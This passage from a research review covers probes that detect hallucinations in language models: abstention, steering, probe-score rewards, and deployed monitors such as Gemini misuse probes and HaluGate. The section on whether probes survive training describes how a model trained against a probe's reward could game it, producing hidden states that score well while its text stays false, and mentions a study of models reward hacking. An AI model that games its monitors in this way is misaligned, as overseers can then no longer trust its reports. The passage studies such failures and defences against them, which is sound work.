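The simplest response to a high score is to abstain, which Obeso and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They used the LoRA probe they trained with a strong penalty for changing the model's output. The probe scored each token as Llama-3.3-70B wrote it, and if any score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer and gave a reply such as "I don't know".

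Without monitoring, the model attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of its attempts right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted only 19.1% but got 50.4% of those right. For every hundred questions, that works out as follows:

| Outcome | No monitoring | Stop above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21.2 | 9.6 |
| Wrong answers | 54.9 | 9.5 |
| No answer | 23.9 | 80.9 |

The monitor stopped 57 answers, about 45 of them wrong and 12 right. Its recall was 83% at a false-positive rate of 55%, far worse than the 95% recall at a 10% false-positive rate that a LoRA probe reached on trivia with the same model. The trivia test was easier because it left out questions with mixed results and scored only the answer tokens, whereas here a high score on any token ended the response.

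The value of this trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores one point, no answer scores zero, and a wrong answer carries a fixed penalty. Monitoring raises the total score if the penalty is more than about 0.26 points. But if the penalty is a full point, the monitored system scores only about 0.2 points per hundred questions, hardly more than a system that never answers.

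Obeso and colleagues found the same pattern of fewer attempts and higher accuracy in every model they tested. They still consider the method impractical where users expect both accuracy and help, because meaningfully reducing hallucinations also removes about half of the correct answers.

### Steering towards the right answer

Abstaining throws away the answer, so it would be better to correct it. Steering attempts this by adding a direction to a hidden state during generation:

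new hidden state = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets how strongly the hidden state is pushed along it. If the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones also helps cause the wrong answers, pushing the opposite way should correct some of them.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions. For v, they took the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and right answers. They added it just before the first token of the answer, at the layer where the probe worked best, and tried three strengths in each direction. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model, strength and direction. Steering at the final layer also corrected no answers.

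This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the probes were poor. Their best AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its answer was a better detector. A direction that separates right answers from wrong ones poorly is unlikely to help correct the wrong ones.

A correction rate of exactly zero is also surprising. The researchers repeated the test with randomly sampled answers, so a few corrections should have appeared by luck even if steering did nothing, because a model that samples will sometimes get a question right on a second try. Steering may have damaged the text, or the strict string matching used for grading may have missed some correct answers. Roy and colleagues don't report how often steering changed an answer at all, which would help to settle this.

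Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Readable but Not Controllable*, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three of them specialised in medicine. The models answered about 21,000 questions from four medical collections. The probes read neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward network, and detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. Using 500 random neurons from a layer of 11,000 to 14,000 worked almost as well as using the best selection, so the signal is spread widely across the layer.

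To test steering, the researchers held back 20% of the questions. They changed the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, or pushed the hidden states along directions that separated wrong answers from right ones. As controls, they changed random neurons and pushed in unrelated directions. Changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger pushes did not make correct answers more likely. Targeted steering showed no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Several of those tests included fewer than 50 wrong answers and could have missed a real effect, but the tests on exam questions had hundreds.

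The detection scores need a correction, though, because they pool four collections with very different error rates. Meditron-7B got 74% of the questions from US medical licensing exams wrong, but only 5% of a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. A detector could therefore score well just by recognising the type of question. The third column of the table shows the AUROC of a detector that uses only the collection a question came from, calculated from the published error rates. The last two columns show scores for probes trained and tested within a single set of exam questions.

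| Model | Probe, all questions | Collection only | Probe, entrance exams | Probe, licensing exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Knowing which collection a question came from explains nearly all of the headline score for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA. However, their probes did better within the two collections about research papers (0.72 to 0.94). If the steering directions also came from pooled data, they may have pointed partly from one type of question to another, which would not help to correct an answer. Llama-3.1-8B is the fairest test of steering, because its probe worked well within each set of exam questions, and steering gave no significant benefit there either.

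### Whether to answer and what to answer

Steering does work for some purposes. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues described known-entity features, which are directions in the hidden states that correspond to whether a model knows the person or thing in the question. According to Obeso and colleagues, these features help determine whether the model tries to answer or abstains.

This is consistent with the two failures, because steering adds the same vector whatever the question is. One direction can be enough for a choice between two options, such as answering or declining, or the "true" and "false" labels that Marks and Tegmark changed in the same way. But the correct answer depends on the question. A vector that replaces "New Haven" with "Hartford" as the capital of Connecticut would also have to replace "Sydney" with "Canberra" for Australia. It could do this only by strengthening recall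 in general, and only if the model had learned both facts.

The scoring in *Detection Without Correction* also would not have shown any effect on abstention. Roy and colleagues counted only right answers as corrections, so a wrong answer that became "I don't know" would have counted as a failure. Six of their seven models were not trained as assistants and would probably rarely decline to answer anyway.

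If this explanation is right, steering should work best where the model has learned the truth but tends to repeat a familiar falsehood. There is some evidence for this. Roy and colleagues cite Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 steering method by Li and colleagues that improved accuracy on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. But neither 2026 study tried known-entity features on its own models, so nobody has yet compared the two kinds of steering under the same conditions.

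Obeso and colleagues also noticed by accident that some of their LoRA probes, trained with little constraint on changes to the model's output, seemed to make the model admit uncertainty more often. They describe this as anecdotal, but it suggests that training a model to detect its errors can also make it more cautious.

### Rewarding a model with probe scores

A third option is to have the model write several versions and use the probe only to rank them, so the facts come from the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, built a training method on this idea in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They applied it to Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, using the LongFact++ prompts.

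The system has four probes, all more complex than a linear one. The first finds checkable claims in the model's text, and the second estimates how likely each claim is to be false. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the system prompts the model to keep, correct or retract the claim. The third probe scores corrections, and the fourth scores retractions. Over 360 training steps, reinforcement learning made high-scoring corrections and retractions more likely. A copy of Gemma without this training also checked that each one was readable and specific, so that the model could not earn a reward with gibberish or a vague apology.

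Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, graded the results on 999 new prompts. The table shows averages per response, calculated from the paper's full results. "Repairs inserted" means the model's corrections and retractions went into the text as it wrote, and it continued from there. The third column subtracts false claims that the model properly corrected or retracted, and adds true claims that it wrongly took back.

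| Version | False claims written | False claims after repairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Original model, repairs inserted | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, no repairs | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, best of 32 repairs inserted | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

The 58% reduction in false claims was measured with the probes running and the model writing 32 candidate repairs for every flagged claim. Training alone removed 10% of the false claims. Using the probes and inserting repairs without training removed 31%, mostly because the model made fewer false claims after a repair was inserted.

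The repairs also leave the original error in the response. In one example, the model writes that Babe Ruth was a 12-time World Series champion, adds "actually, let me check that", and then gives the correct total of seven. In the best version, the probes detected about 5.4 false claims per response. The model corrected 1.2 of these and properly retracted 1.9.

The main weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled both the probes' training data and the test results, as Claude did in the tests by Obeso and colleagues. The system may therefore have earned credit for "correcting" true claims that Gemini wrongly judged false. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but an independent grader would have provided stronger evidence.

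The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per response without inserted repairs and about 59 with them, compared with 63.6 before training. These drops are much too small to explain its improvement. Scores on most standard tests barely changed, though accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards from probe scores cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, while fact-checking every repair using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. When the untrained Gemma model wrote 256 repairs for each flagged error, choosing among them by probe score raised the share of good repairs from 17% to 34%, while choosing by Gemma's own ratings raised it only to 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on self-ratings made the model hallucinate more.

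### Whether the probes survived the training

Rewarding a model for its probe scores could make the probe unreliable. If the probe read the hidden states of the model being trained, the model could learn to produce hidden states that score well while its text stayed just as false. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, explains that the researchers tried to prevent this by having the probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text from the model being trained. The model being trained could then raise its reward only by changing what it wrote.

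The two probes that detect false claims still worked well after the model was trained, catching 61% of the false claims that Gemini found, compared with 62% on the original model. About 88% of their flags on the trained model were correct. When repairs were inserted in the text, the share they caught fell to 56%, perhaps because the repairs made the text less like the probes' training data. The probes determined which claims the model had to reconsider, but their scores were not part of the reward.

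The two probes that score repairs faced the harder test, because training optimized the model directly against their scores. The repairs they selected were equally good whether they ran on the trained model's hidden states or the frozen copy's. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the trained model's hidden states still mean the same thing. The improvement in the repairs is better evidence that the model did not just learn to raise the probes' scores without fixing more errors. By Gemini's grades, the share of caught errors that received a good repair rose from 17% to 52% with a single attempt.

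After training, however, the scores were less useful for choosing among repairs. Using them to pick from 32 candidates raised the original model's share of good repairs from 17% to 31%, but the trained model's only from 52% to 55%. Training may have already taught the model most of what the probes could reward, or the probes may have become worse at distinguishing its good repairs from its bad ones.

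The reward also made the model more likely to give up true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. It kept about 37% of these claims before training and almost none afterwards, because keeping a claim never earned a reward. Each response contained about one such false alarm, so the trained model regularly took back something true. In about 3% of responses, a mistaken repair disrupted the rest of the text. In one, the model correctly described a Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, then said that it had never heard of it. It kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

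In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) report a much worse outcome in arithmetic. A linear probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but when they added its score to the training reward, the model's performance collapsed. In their subtitle, they attribute the difference between safe and unsafe uses of a probe to the design of the training. Prasad and colleagues likewise accept that their frozen copy may no longer be enough protection if training runs longer.

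## Whether deployed systems use hallucination probes

Some companies run probes in products, but the probes they have described in public detect things other than hallucinations. No research paper or company post on deployed probes up to December 2026 describes a probe that reads the hidden states of the model serving users and flags its false statements. Such a product may still exist, because companies rarely have to disclose how they monitor their models, and a laboratory might mention a probe only in a system card, the long report it publishes with a new model. Goodfire says it offers customers monitors that run while a model is in use, so a private deployment is quite possible.

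In September 2025, Obeso and colleagues, who developed the best-known probes for long text, called the probes' reliability "insufficient for production deployment" because they missed too many fabricated entities and because stopping doubtful answers also stopped too many correct ones.

Prasad and colleagues later cut false claims by 58% on test prompts, but Goodfire's product page, *Large Language Models*, lists this as a research result. In Latent Space's February 2026 podcast interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, described hallucination detection as an ongoing project. One of the hosts said that some work on models detecting their own hallucinations is "also deployed for efficiency", but he didn't name a system.

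### Probes that read users' messages

The clearest case of a deployed probe comes from Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the deployment of probes that detect attempted misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The paper's accuracy figures come from test sets, not live use.

The Japanese company Rakuten uses probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* says the aim is to remove these details before the message goes to an outside model provider. A probe on the provider's model would run too late. Rakuten instead runs the probe on the hidden states of a "sidecar", a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B that processes each message first. According to Deng, the probe checks all of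 Rakuten's user queries every day.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the design of a probe that detects personal data. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels, turns each of a Llama model's hidden states into 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once. A random forest then classifies each token from those features. The probe scored an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model to find the data. Prompted large models performed about as well as the probe but cost 10 to 500 times as much.

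The probe's closest competitor was DeBERTa, a small text model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task. DeBERTa found as many items as the probe when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches also counted. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is better for some uses. With a sidecar, however, a company can add more probes at almost no extra running cost.

Rakuten's probes, and those that Kramár and colleagues tested, run on the user's text. A hallucination probe usually has to run on the model's output as it is generated, which is harder to set up. Its task is also harder because it has to detect, for example, whether a phone number is correct, not just whether the text is a phone number.

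### HaluGate and grounding checks

Detectors that need only text are easier to add to a product. *Token-Level Truth* introduces one called HaluGate, built by developers of vLLM, a leading open-source program for running language models. HaluGate looks for statements that are not supported by the results of tool calls, such as database lookups that the model requests before it answers.

In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate handles this in three steps:

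1. A classifier reads the user's prompt and decides whether it calls for facts. Without this step, HaluGate might flag a poem as unsupported.
2. A second classifier reads the tool result, the question and the answer together, and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. HaluGate joins neighbouring tokens that score above a threshold (0.8 by default) into spans, here "1950" and "500 meters".
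3. A third classifier compares each span with the tool result. If the result supports the span, HaluGate drops the flag. Otherwise it labels the span as either contradicted or merely unsupported.

All three classifiers are versions of ModernBERT, a text model with 149 million parameters. They don't use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so HaluGate can check a closed model's text as easily as an open model's.

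The second step is not very accurate by itself, with an F1 of 59%. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. The third step can only remove flags, so it can correct false alarms but can't recover hallucinations the second step missed. Even if it removed every false alarm and no correct flags, F1 would rise only to about 69%. The post gives no accuracy figure for the whole pipeline.

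HaluGate adds 76 milliseconds to a typical response and 162 to a slow one, which is little compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that vLLM allows for generating the answer. Longer sources take more time, and with 16,000 tokens of source text, the second step alone takes about 365 milliseconds. vLLM also claims that the first step makes the system 72.2% more efficient because about 35% of prompts don't need checking. It is unclear how, since skipping 35% of prompts of similar length would save only about 35% of the checking.

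Cloud providers sell grounding checks that do a similar job. The customer's application sends the source and the model's answer, and the service returns a judgment of how well the source supports the answer. Openlayer's *Production AI Hallucination Detection (July 2026)* claims that most production systems now combine at least three methods: fixed rules, automated scoring (often by another language model), and guardrails that block poorly grounded answers. Openlayer sells monitoring tools, so its claim is weak evidence of how common these checks are. *Token-Level Truth* doesn't name any organisation that uses HaluGate.

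These detectors don't replace a hallucination probe, because they need a source to compare the answer with. If a model states without any lookup that Einstein was born in 1900, HaluGate can only mark the answer as unverified. Obeso's probes can catch this kind of error, so a product could reasonably use both.

### Getting at the hidden states

APIs usually don't provide hidden states, so only the owner of a closed model can put a probe on it. This also limits research. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) measured how often models game their tasks, using three open models, whose internal computations outsiders can read.

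A sidecar like Rakuten's would avoid the problem, and Obeso's probes worked almost as well on text from other models as on text from their own. But every probe did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model states correct facts that the probe's own model never learned, which makes those facts look fabricated. A small sidecar that checks a much larger closed model would probably be affected most.

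Companies that run open models have a different problem, because the programs that serve these models are built for speed and don't output hidden states. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company modified one such program, SGLang, to collect hidden states from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. SGLang joins tokens from many requests into one batch and splits long prompts into pieces, so Goodfire had to record which text each hidden state came from. SGLang also divided the model among eight GPUs, each of which did part of every calculation, so Goodfire copied the hidden states just after the GPUs had combined their results.

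The modified program processed 14,000 tokens a second on eight GPUs. The hidden states it saved from one layer for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression. A live probe that computed its score on the GPU and kept only one four-byte number per token would need 12 gigabytes for the same text.

Running a probe while the model generates text is harder, but necessary to flag errors as they appear. Goodfire collected hidden states only while the model read finished text, which it can do many tokens at a time. During generation, the model produces one token after another, and serving programs often replay a pre-recorded sequence of GPU operations to save time. This makes it difficult to insert an extra step, and Goodfire chose not to support these recordings. Goodfire did steer Kimi K2 during generation by building on the same software, which shows that access is possible at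 that stage, but Mark Bissell of Goodfire told Latent Space that the demonstration was "pretty hacky" and fragile.

### Long inputs and new model versions

A probe that does well in tests may fail on the text that users send. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on both short prompts and long ones, many with hundreds of thousands of tokens. The table compares three ways to turn token scores into one score for the prompt. "Missed" is the share of target prompts that the probe failed to flag, and "false alarms" is the share of ordinary prompts that it flagged.

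| How the probe combines token scores | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest point of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest average of any ten tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The first probe averages over the whole prompt, so the few tokens that matter have little effect on its score when the prompt is long, and it missed nearly everything. The second uses the highest score in the text, so a longer text is more likely to trigger a false alarm. Obeso's abstention system had a similar rule, which stopped an answer if any single token scored too high, so it might also raise more false alarms on long answers. The third probe is more complex and largely avoids both problems. Training an attention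 probe directly on long prompts gave similar results but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

Real text can also be hard to get for training. Rakuten could not use its customers' personal data, so Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages and used real ones only to test them. Probes on the sparse autoencoder's features generalized better from synthetic to real messages than probes on the raw hidden states. Deng says Goodfire has often found the reverse in other detection tasks, including hallucination, when the training data was good. A team would therefore have to test both kinds of probe on its own data.

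The team would also have to repeat these tests for each new version of the serving model. A small update may not require a new probe, since Prasad and colleagues' probes still worked after Gemma received further training. But Goodfire calls this "only a first data point", and a model with a different architecture would need its own probe.

Labeling data to test a probe costs much less than labeling data to train one. To estimate recall to within about 5 percentage points, a team needs roughly 320 fabricated entities, or somewhat more if errors cluster in the same responses. If 200 labeled responses supplied enough of them, the labels would cost about $140, a tenth of what Obeso's smallest training sets cost. Keeping the test set similar to what users currently ask may be more work than labeling it.

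### Choosing a threshold and a response

Someone also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds using a weighted sum of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed case, because the misuse they were looking for is very rare.

With those weights, the hallucination probes described by Obeso and colleagues would not be worth running at their usual threshold. At 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, the total penalty would be 10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.30 = 1.3. A probe that never flagged anything would get 1.0, so the owner should switch the probe off or raise its threshold. If both errors counted equally, the penalty would be only 0.4, and the probe would be well worth running. Hallucinations are more common than misuse, which is a reason to weight the two errors more equally, but the right choice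 depends on what happens after a flag.

HaluGate offers four settings for handling a flagged answer. It can block the answer, insert a warning in the text, send a warning only to the customer's software, or only record the flag. If the warning goes only to the software, the customer can decide later whether to show a disclaimer or send the answer to a person for review. A false alarm does little harm if it only adds a log entry, but much more if it blocks a correct answer.

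Another option is a cascade, in which the probe's score settles the clear cases and a larger model checks the uncertain ones. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Bhatnagar and colleagues built a similar system for hallucinations, in which the model answers the questions that its probe scores as safe and a stronger model answers the rest.

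A product could also search the web for details the probe flags. The search could clear most of the probe's false alarms, but fabricated entities the probe missed would still reach the user.
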